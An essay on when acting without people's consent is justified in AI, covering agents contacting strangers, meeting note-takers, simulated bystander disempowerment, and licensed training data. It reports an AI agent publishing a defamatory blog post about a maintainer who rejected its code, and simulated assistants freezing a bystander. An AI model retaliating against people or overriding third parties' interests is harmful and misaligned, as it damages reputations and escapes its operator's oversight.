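A more sensible approach is to judge the request separately from what it asks for. The recruiter's agent could write to the chemist, say that it is an AI system working for a named person at a named firm, and ask whether that person may send her details of a job. She can read this in a few seconds and is free to ignore it. If she doesn't reply, the agent should not write again.

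This works less well as agents become more common. If 200 agents each send the chemist one polite request in the same week, she has to deal with 200 requests, even though no sender has behaved badly. It would be better if she could answer once, for example with a public setting that shows agents whether they may write to her. r/changemyview did something similar for a whole forum by banning undisclosed AI content.

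People who want to hear from agents can also contact them first. AI Village lets its agents reply without approval to anyone who has contacted them. On the day of the ban, a member of the public who was already in touch with one of the agents suggested a website where people could request the agents' help, and the agents built a working form within hours.

Asking people for consent means contacting them without it, but this is mostly a problem when the AI agent only plans to send a message. An unexpected email is a much smaller intrusion than cancelling someone's booking or publishing an article about her.

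### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a small improvement to its code, and Shambaugh closed the submission. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously later that month and called the project a social experiment, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh published the operator's statement and the document that defined the agent's personality. The document included instructions not to "stand down" if the agent was right and not to be unpleasant or leak private information, followed by "everything else is fair game". The operator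 denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, but usually answered the agent's reports of comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent kept running for six days after the post went up.

Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post by itself, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. Which of these is true makes little difference to the question of consent, because Shambaugh had just dealt with the agent's submission and was easy to reach. If the agent acted alone, Shambaugh bore the consequences of the operator's choice not to review posts about named people, even though reviewing them would only have meant reading a draft now and then.

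The harm was also difficult to undo. The agent later published an apology, but the attack stayed online. According to Shambaugh, Ars Technica then ran an article about the case with quotations from him that an AI tool had made up. The journalists could have asked him for real ones.

### Bystanders in a simulated grid

An agent can harm people without contacting them or writing about them. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the few available meeting rooms, which makes it harder for everyone else to organise their work. The researchers call this kind of effect bystander disempowerment and studied it in simulations.

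To measure it, they used a quantity called empowerment, which represents how much influence someone's actions have on what happens next. For a person in state *s*, looking *H* steps ahead, it is

E = I(actions over the next H steps; state after H steps | current state s)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures in bits how much the person's actions reveal about the outcome. Suppose someone picks at random from four moves, each of which leads to a different square. Her empowerment over one step is 2 bits. It falls to 1.5 bits if boxes block two of the moves, so that she stays put when she tries either, and to zero if boxes block all four.

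Each simulation put a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes on a five-by-five grid. Yang and colleagues added up the bystander's empowerment over each run, giving later steps less weight, and compared the total with the one when the assistant acted at random. If the total was lower with the trained assistant, that assistant had disempowered the bystander.

Some assistants were trained to increase the user's empowerment, and others to infer the user's goal and help achieve it. Neither kind of training accounted for the bystander's interests. This table shows the share of layouts, out of 100 per row, in which the bystander lost influence.

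| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The most capable assistant did the least damage under one objective and the most under the other. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant trained to infer goals treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze her to stop it. The other objective already modeled the bystander as moving at random, so the assistant had less to gain by stopping her. Some assistants did harm by leaving things alone. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant learned to leave it there because moving it would never help the user.

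The researchers also tried an objective that added the bystander's empowerment to the user's. They tested it on 106 layouts in which the assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the others. However, the user reached fewer goals.

These percentages don't predict what happens in an office, because the grids are tiny and the simulated bystanders follow a fixed method and can't complain or adapt. But the results undermine one common reason for not asking, that the user means no harm. The assistants hurt the bystander even though nobody in the simulation wanted to, because nothing in their training represented what she wanted. Asking real people is a way to get that information.

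### Finding out and objecting

People who were not asked for consent can at least have a way to object afterwards. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about AI agents and related systems to see what they revealed about accountability. Thirty clearly described effects on third parties. Only one clearly described a way to challenge what a system had done, and it was a general work on designing AI that people can contest, not a description of an agent. Another 28 mentioned the subject but didn't give enough detail.

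The audit covers only what documents disclose, so some of the systems may have complaint procedures that their documents don't mention. One person did the main coding. Most of the documents were research papers, where few readers would look for a complaints procedure, and none of these clearly disclosed one. But only one of the other 17 documents, which included technical manuals and governance frameworks, clearly did so.

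The same documents were much better at describing what agents do. Shi and DiFranzo found that 40 clearly described the agents' tools and 37 clearly described records of their actions. Such records help developers find errors, but they don't help a passenger who doesn't know that an agent cancelled her booking. She needs to be told what the agent did, which organisation is responsible, and how to get it corrected.

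More detailed records could make things worse for non-users. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, point out that the logs people need to trace an agent's mistakes can become a form of surveillance. If OpenClaw logged everything it read in the shared workspace, it would create a second copy of the team's messages. A short notice to the person affected avoids this because it only has to cover the action that involved her.

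### What agency law expects

Agency law has long governed cases in which one person (the principal) authorises another (the agent) to act on their behalf. The agent owes loyalty to the principal rather than to third parties. But the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, says that agents are liable for the wrongs they commit against third parties, even when following instructions. The principal is often liable too, for example if the agent was an employee doing her job, or if the principal was careless in choosing or supervising the agent.

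A principal's authority doesn't extend to other people's rights. If an employee isn't allowed to publish a colleague's private messages, she can't authorise an assistant to do it. She also can't consent on the colleague's behalf just because they share a channel. He must have given her that power, or done something that makes others reasonably believe he has.

These rules were written for human agents, and the *Restatement* treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. Courts will probably be unsympathetic to users who blame the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements and ordered the airline to compensate a customer the chatbot had misinformed.

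Treating an agent as a tool rightly puts responsibility on people, but it leaves a third party with fewer people to hold responsible. If a human assistant had written the attack on Shambaugh, Shambaugh could have held both the assistant and the employer responsible. With a software agent, he has only the operator, who is anonymous, and perhaps the companies that supplied the software. Jenkins and colleagues note that an agent may combine a model, plug-ins and other services from different suppliers, which makes it hard to tell who controlled a particular decision.

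An operator who lets an agent act on strangers should therefore be identifiable to them. The operator should also supervise the agent at least as closely as they would a new human assistant. Few employers would tell a new assistant to answer every complaint without asking first.

### Recording people in meetings

AI note-takers join video calls, then record and transcribe what people say. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, a class action filed in federal court in California in August 2025, a man who had no account with Otter alleges that its note-taker recorded one of his calls without his consent. He also alleges that Otter uses such recordings to train its speech recognition and leaves its customers to get permission from everyone else on a call.

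This is asymmetric consent in a setting where asking is very easy. The people on the call are already talking to one another, and the note-taker could ask them before it starts recording. Transcription doesn't depend on secrecy, so asking would not defeat the purpose. At worst, somebody would refuse and one of the others would have to take notes.

AI note-takers often appear in the list of participants, but staying on a call with one isn't always tacit consent, because people aren't always free to leave. A job applicant, for example, is unlikely to walk out of an interview because of a note-taker. She also can't tell from the list whether the call will be used to train AI models.

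U.S. federal law generally allows someone to record a conversation if one party to it consents, while California requires everyone's consent if the conversation is confidential. A good argument for the federal rule is that an employee whose boss threatens her in private may need a secret recording as evidence, and asking for consent would defeat the purpose. But this argument doesn't apply to a company that wants recordings to improve its product. The company could still give its customer a transcript and keep the recording out of training unless everyone on the call had agreed.

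## When the developer has made consent impracticable

Developers who say that asking for consent is impracticable have often chosen the design that makes it so, and it is hard to see why that choice should help justify acting without consent. For example, a company that makes an AI note-taker might be unable to ask everyone on a call for permission because it wrote the software without a way to ask.

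### Promises that people can no longer keep

Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", which means that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. A developer could argue from this principle that it has no duty to ask for consent because it can't ask.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gave the standard counterexample in 1984. Adams promises at noon to meet Brown at six. At five he goes to a cinema 65 minutes from the meeting place, so he can no longer arrive on time. If the principle has no exceptions, Adams's duty to meet Brown ended when he sat down in the cinema. Yet if Adams phones at six, Brown could naturally say that Adams ought to be there, even though they both know he can't be.

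Vranas (2007) defends the principle in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*. On his account, a duty ends once someone can't fulfil it, but new duties usually replace it, such as a duty to apologise or pay a penalty. He imagines someone who has promised to return a rare book to a friend by 9 a.m. but has lost it in a distant country. At 8:30 she gets the chance to buy the only other copy, which her friend would be almost as glad to have. She clearly ought to buy it, but she doesn't also have a duty to return the original by nine, so that duty must already have ended.

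Most people seem to judge such cases by blame. *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which people read two versions of a story about Adams, who has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon. If Adams's car broke down on the way, 68% denied that he still ought to meet Brown, but if he changed his mind and stayed at home until it was too late, 60% said he still ought to. This is good evidence that the principle that "ought" implies "can" isn't true simply because of what "ought" means, but it can't show what Adams owes Brown.

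In *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, Bradley (2024) suggests that each side is right in a different conversation. There is no use telling Adams to be somewhere he can't reach when he is deciding what to do next. But when Brown is deciding whether to blame him, Adams's inability is an excuse only if he isn't to blame for it.

Suppose a developer trains a model and throws away its record of whose writing it used. It can no longer contact those writers, but it can't offer the missing record as an excuse for not having their consent. The developer can still publish what it knows about its sources, keep better records, and leave text of unknown origin out of its next model.

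A developer is to blame for an obstacle to obtaining consent if it could have foreseen the obstacle and had no good reason to create it. A hospital that removes names from its records to protect patients also makes those patients harder to contact, but it shouldn't be blamed for that. Adams would also have a good excuse if he had missed lunch because he stopped to help at a car crash.

Using "ought implies can" to defend scraping has a more basic problem. Adams promised to do something, and it became impossible. If a developer needs a writer's consent, its duty is not to use her work without it, and it can always fulfil that duty by leaving her work alone. So even a developer that did nothing to cause the difficulty of getting consent needs another argument that going ahead is acceptable.

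### Whether the obstacle was avoidable

Laurijssen and colleagues conclude that researchers have a moral responsibility to build an infrastructure for requesting consent, even if this causes them hardship. They contrast studies of health records with emergency research. A doctor treating a cardiac arrest has only minutes, while a team planning to study old records has time to set up a way to ask. They also warn that if committees accept impracticality too easily, researchers may design studies in which consent is infeasible, for instance by cutting costs.

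Building a way to ask for consent doesn't always work. Laurijssen and colleagues cite a trial of two painkillers in which family doctors enrolled too few patients, even though the researchers had tried hard to make the consent procedure easy for them. Researchers who have made that effort have a much stronger case for proceeding without consent than those who never tried.

One test is whether the obstacle existed before the developer chose its design. The writers on a forum that closed ten years ago were already impossible to contact before any AI company wanted their posts. A company that scrapes a live forum and discards the usernames creates the obstacle itself. Another company that downloads the scraped text still has a duty to ask, even if it never had the names, because it chose that dataset. Otherwise, any company could avoid the duty by getting its data from a supplier.

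Copyright has a similar problem. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues point out in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) that the open licences on large web collections such as FineWeb cover the collection but not the individual documents in it. Relying on such a licence therefore does not give a developer permission from the people who wrote the text.

It also matters whether a smaller or slower version of the project would allow consent. Suppose a manager gives an AI agent one hour to rearrange a conference, which means changing 40 people's travel bookings. Few of them will reply within the hour, but the manager set that deadline. If nothing depends on finishing today, she can make asking practicable by waiting until tomorrow.

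A smaller or slower project has drawbacks. Laurijssen and colleagues say a committee that refuses a waiver should consider whether the study will take longer, give a less precise answer, use up money meant for other studies, or never happen. A committee may decide that these losses are too great, but only the last means the study is impracticable.

A developer should also say whether it has trouble reaching people or expects them to refuse. Kandpal and colleagues note that the number of websites blocking AI crawlers rose sharply in mid-2023, as more people learned that companies were training models on web text. A company that hurries to copy sites before their owners block it expects them to refuse and has no trouble reaching them. Likewise, a developer that won't pay the price a newspaper asks has already reached the newspaper and received an answer.

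The last question is whether the developer asked the people it could reach. If it has email addresses for half the authors in a collection, it can ask them for consent and plead impracticality only for the rest, which is a smaller and more believable claim.

### Photographs of people who agreed

Sony AI asked people for consent to use their photographs in a dataset called FHIBE, which Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) describe in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. The dataset contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Developers use it to test whether image-recognition systems work equally well for different kinds of people.

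Participants sent in pictures of themselves after reading a consent form that explained how Sony AI would use and share their data. They can withdraw at any time and keep their payment, and the researchers promise to replace withdrawn pictures as far as possible. The researchers couldn't ask strangers who appeared in the background for consent, so they used software to paint over them and then checked every image by hand.

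The team spent nearly $308,500 collecting 28,703 images, or $10.75 each, and kept these 10,318. It spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. The total comes to about $74 for each image kept, not counting the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project at various times over two to three years. The people in the pictures earned a median of 12 times their applicable minimum wage.

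FHIBE was enough for testing. Xiang and colleagues used it to show that systems that identify the parts of a face do worse on older people, largely because of grey or white facial hair. Of the 27 earlier datasets they compared it with, only four mentioned consent, and creators had withdrawn seven. A company is now mistaken if it says it has to test for bias on scraped photographs because nobody can collect better ones.

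Training an image model takes far more pictures. At $10.75 each, a million would cost about $11 million and a billion about $11 billion. A large AI company could pay $11 million, but $11 billion would stop most projects. Nozick saw no good reason to treat very expensive agreements differently from impossible ones, so he might have accepted the larger cost as an excuse. An argument from cost alone would be less likely to succeed under the American research rules. The price might also fall, since later projects can copy Sony AI's procedures, though Xiang and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out how to do this at the scale of training.

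Developers often object that people who agree to take part are unrepresentative, but the evidence from FHIBE is mixed. About 45% of its images come from Africa, compared with 3% or less in three widely used datasets whose subjects were not asked for consent. A team that recruits people can choose whom to look for, while a scraper gets whoever is online. But FHIBE's images are less varied in other ways. People tend to stand close to the camera in the middle of the frame, which probably made them easier for the systems to recognise.

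### Text that developers have permission to use

The Common Pile is an attempt to avoid unlicensed text. Kandpal and colleagues gathered eight terabytes from 30 sources, including scientific papers, court decisions, old books, computer code and discussion sites. They took only works in the public domain or under an open licence, which lets anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose.

The team had to check licences carefully, because people often republish other people's work under licences they have no right to grant. For this reason, it left out a large collection of YouTube transcripts and picked more than 2,000 channels by hand instead. It also searched web pages for licence notices, then manually checked the 1,000 sites with the most text. Many of those pages had an open licence for a picture but not for the article beside it.

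Kandpal and colleagues then trained two models with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) each, one on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and the other on two trillion. The models performed about as well as others of the same size trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text, such as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2. They did especially well on programming and academic knowledge, and worse on some tests of common sense. A likely reason is that the Common Pile contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport. Training on text like the divorce post seems to help models in ways that training on court decisions doesn't.

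The team also had a limited supply of permitted text. To reach two trillion training tokens, it had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of similar size, did better on most tests, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from leaving out unlicensed work.

Later projects have extended this approach. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained only on the Common Pile, and reports that it is the best open model of its size on the tasks tested. *MixtureVitae* (2025) adds synthetic math and reasoning exercises to permitted text. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compares that mixture with FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of web pages, by training models of the same size on the same number of tokens.

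| Test | MixtureVitae | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| CommonSenseQA | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Average of nine other tests | 0.59 | 0.64 |

The overall averages are close only because of two tests where practice with similar questions raises scores. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* concludes that licensing status alone doesn't predict performance, since filtering and the choice of material also matter. Kandpal and colleagues avoided synthetic text because the models that generate it may have been trained on unlicensed work. A developer that uses such text may still depend on the work of people whose consent nobody sought.

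An open licence is also a weaker form of permission than the consent forms at Sony AI. Someone who answered a programming question in 2012 had to accept the site's licence in order to post, and probably wasn't thinking about language models. Still, many of these licences explicitly cover media and formats "now known or hereafter devised", so the author agreed to uses she couldn't foresee. That gives a developer more to rely on than a guess about what she would have said. But she can't license other people's privacy. Xiang and colleagues complain that developers often treat a photographer's licence as if it also gave the consent of the person in the photograph. A writer's licence likewise doesn't give the consent of the husband she describes.

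### The Dutch experiment

The developers of the Dutch language model GPT-NL have gone further by negotiating for text as well. A team of about 25 people is building the model with €13.5 million of public money, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live*. The developers reached an agreement with the association of the country's commercial news publishers, which together with the national news agency supplied more than 20 billion tokens, according to *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) by TNO, the Dutch research organisation that leads the project. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes the openly licensed part of the training data, which includes 36 billion Dutch tokens that were in no other training collection.

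The deal is strong evidence against the claim that licensing a whole country's newspapers is impracticable. The publishers can also withdraw. The developers admit that they can't retrain the model every time one does, so they agreed beforehand that a publisher that leaves would instead keep receiving its compensation until the next version comes out.

The model has been disappointing so far. Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026) discusses test results from late 2025, before the developers had finished training the model. On each of four Dutch tests, at least two of three rival models beat it, although none was made specifically for Dutch. On factual knowledge it scored barely better than guessing. According to Computer Weekly, the project's research and development manager said in its February 2026 progress report that the model beats older models such as GPT-3 at summarising,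 but GPT-3 dates from 2020.

Open Future blames GPT-NL's lower scores on its restriction to permitted text. *Apertus*, which used web pages unless their owners had objected, did better on all four tests with a smaller model. Open Future adds that this wasn't a controlled experiment, because the two models differ in many other ways. Some of GPT-NL's restrictions had nothing to do with consent. Its developers left out Wikipedia, whose authors had already licensed their work, because they feared that the licence would force them to give the model away. Open Future thinks they were almost certainly wrong.

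GPT-NL shows how little permitted text there may be in a smaller language. Fewer than 55 billion tokens of its training data were in Dutch, while one public web collection it didn't use contains more than 150 billion. Some of that text comes from people no developer could find, and a claim of impracticability is strongest for this text. The rest comes from sites with owners and working contact pages, but a small team may not have had the money to approach them.

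### The claim that it is impossible

OpenAI (2024) told a House of Lords committee that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials", because copyright covers almost everything people write, including blog and forum posts. It said that a model trained only on books and drawings more than a century old would be an interesting experiment but wouldn't meet people's needs.

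The statement was probably true, but copyrighted works can be used with permission. Much of the Common Pile is copyrighted material that its owners have licensed. OpenAI compared using everything with using only very old works, and left out the option of using newer works with their owners' agreement. It was already doing some of this. The same document mentions a deal with the Associated Press, continuing negotiations with other publishers, and ways for website owners to opt out. OpenAI also wrote that copyright law doesn't forbid training. If that is right, it had no legal need to show that getting permission was impossible.

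Since then, Kandpal and colleagues have matched the smallest version of Llama 2, which Meta released a few months before OpenAI wrote its evidence. Nobody has matched the leading models this way. OpenAI may therefore have been right that a leading model needs more text than anyone can get permission for, but the projects so far are weak evidence for this because they had so little money. GPT-NL's entire budget would buy very little computing power by a large company's standards.

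Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying even low wages to the people who wrote a training set's text would cost billions of dollars. Leading AI companies already spend billions on computers, so that expense alone doesn't make consent impracticable. Consent would be impracticable only if developers couldn't get enough permissions even with that money, because too many writers were impossible to find.

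The word "leading" makes the claim harder to assess because it describes a rank. Aiming to outperform competitors rules out asking for consent whenever those competitors don't ask. If every developer had to ask, one of them would still have the leading model, though it would probably be worse than today's. That loss could matter a great deal if, for example, the model were less reliable on medical questions. A developer that wants to rely on this loss should say what its model has to be able to do and show that the model can't learn to do it from permitted text.

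### Losing to a company that does not ask

The developers' most practical reply concerns competition. Loakman and Lin note that a rule requiring permission could favour companies in countries with looser copyright laws, because those companies would have much more text. OpenAI made a related argument in its later response to a British government consultation on copyright and AI, where it tied Britain's leadership in AI to policies that recognise "the crucial role of data".

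Suppose two companies share a market worth 10, and asking for consent costs a company 2. If both ask or neither does, their models are equally good and they split the market. If only one asks, it has a worse model and wins 2 of the 10. The table shows what a company earns after subtracting any cost of asking.

| | Its rival asks | Its rival does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| The company asks | 3 | 0 |
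| The company does not ask | 8 | 5 |

If only one company asks for consent, it earns nothing, so its complaint is genuine. But if both have to ask, each still earns 3. The industry can afford to ask even though one company acting alone can't. That is a good reason for a rule that binds every company, but a poor reason for an exception, which would leave the competitive pressure unchanged. The companies won't choose such a rule themselves, because each earns 5 when nobody asks and the writers bear the loss.

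A drug company that obtained consent for its trials would also be at a disadvantage if a rival skipped it, but that would not make consent impracticable. A developer that cites competition as its reason for not asking has an even weaker case if it campaigns against requiring all developers to ask, because it is helping to preserve the disadvantage it complains about.

The best version of the argument from competition is that foreign developers make a general rule harder to enforce. But a country can regulate the models sold there as well as the training done there. Open Future proposes a levy on the revenue of all commercial models trained on public text, wherever their developers are. The levy would remove much of the competitive advantage of not paying, but writers would get money in exchange for giving up their right to refuse consent.

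### Who decides that asking is impracticable

In medical research, an ethics committee makes this decision before the study begins. The researchers still choose the design, but the committee can ask why they need so many patients or whether they could wait a year, and it gains nothing if the study goes ahead. Laurijssen and colleagues point out that a committee would lose credibility if researchers learned that it accepted any excuse. The committee's main weakness is that it mostly hears from researchers, who know far more about the project than it does.

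A company that scrapes text in Europe assesses for itself whether its interests prevail and whether informing people individually would take too much effort. A regulator or court may review that assessment later, but by then the company may have finished the model, and it can argue that removing anyone's text is no longer feasible. It would then be in the same position as Adams in the cinema. Reviewers can prevent this by judging a developer on what it could have done before training and by asking for the records it made at the time.

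The person at a company who can't get consent may not have caused the problem. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025), which draws on interviews with 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, describes well-intentioned practitioners who struggle to get consent at scale. An engineer who inherits a scraped dataset and has a month to use it can't ask millions of writers for permission, but her company can, or could have, because it set the deadline and chose the data. The engineer has an excuse that her employer doesn't, so an assessment of whether consent was impracticable should consider what the company was able to do.

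When an AI agent acts without someone's consent, often nobody has decided that it should. The operator gives the agent a task, and the agent finds an address or a calendar and acts without anyone considering whether it could have asked first. The operator may not know whom the agent will affect, and the company that sells it may have built it with no way to pause for a stranger's answer. A committee can't review every email, but someone can review the design once, before release, to check that the agent can ask, wait for a reply and accept a refusal.
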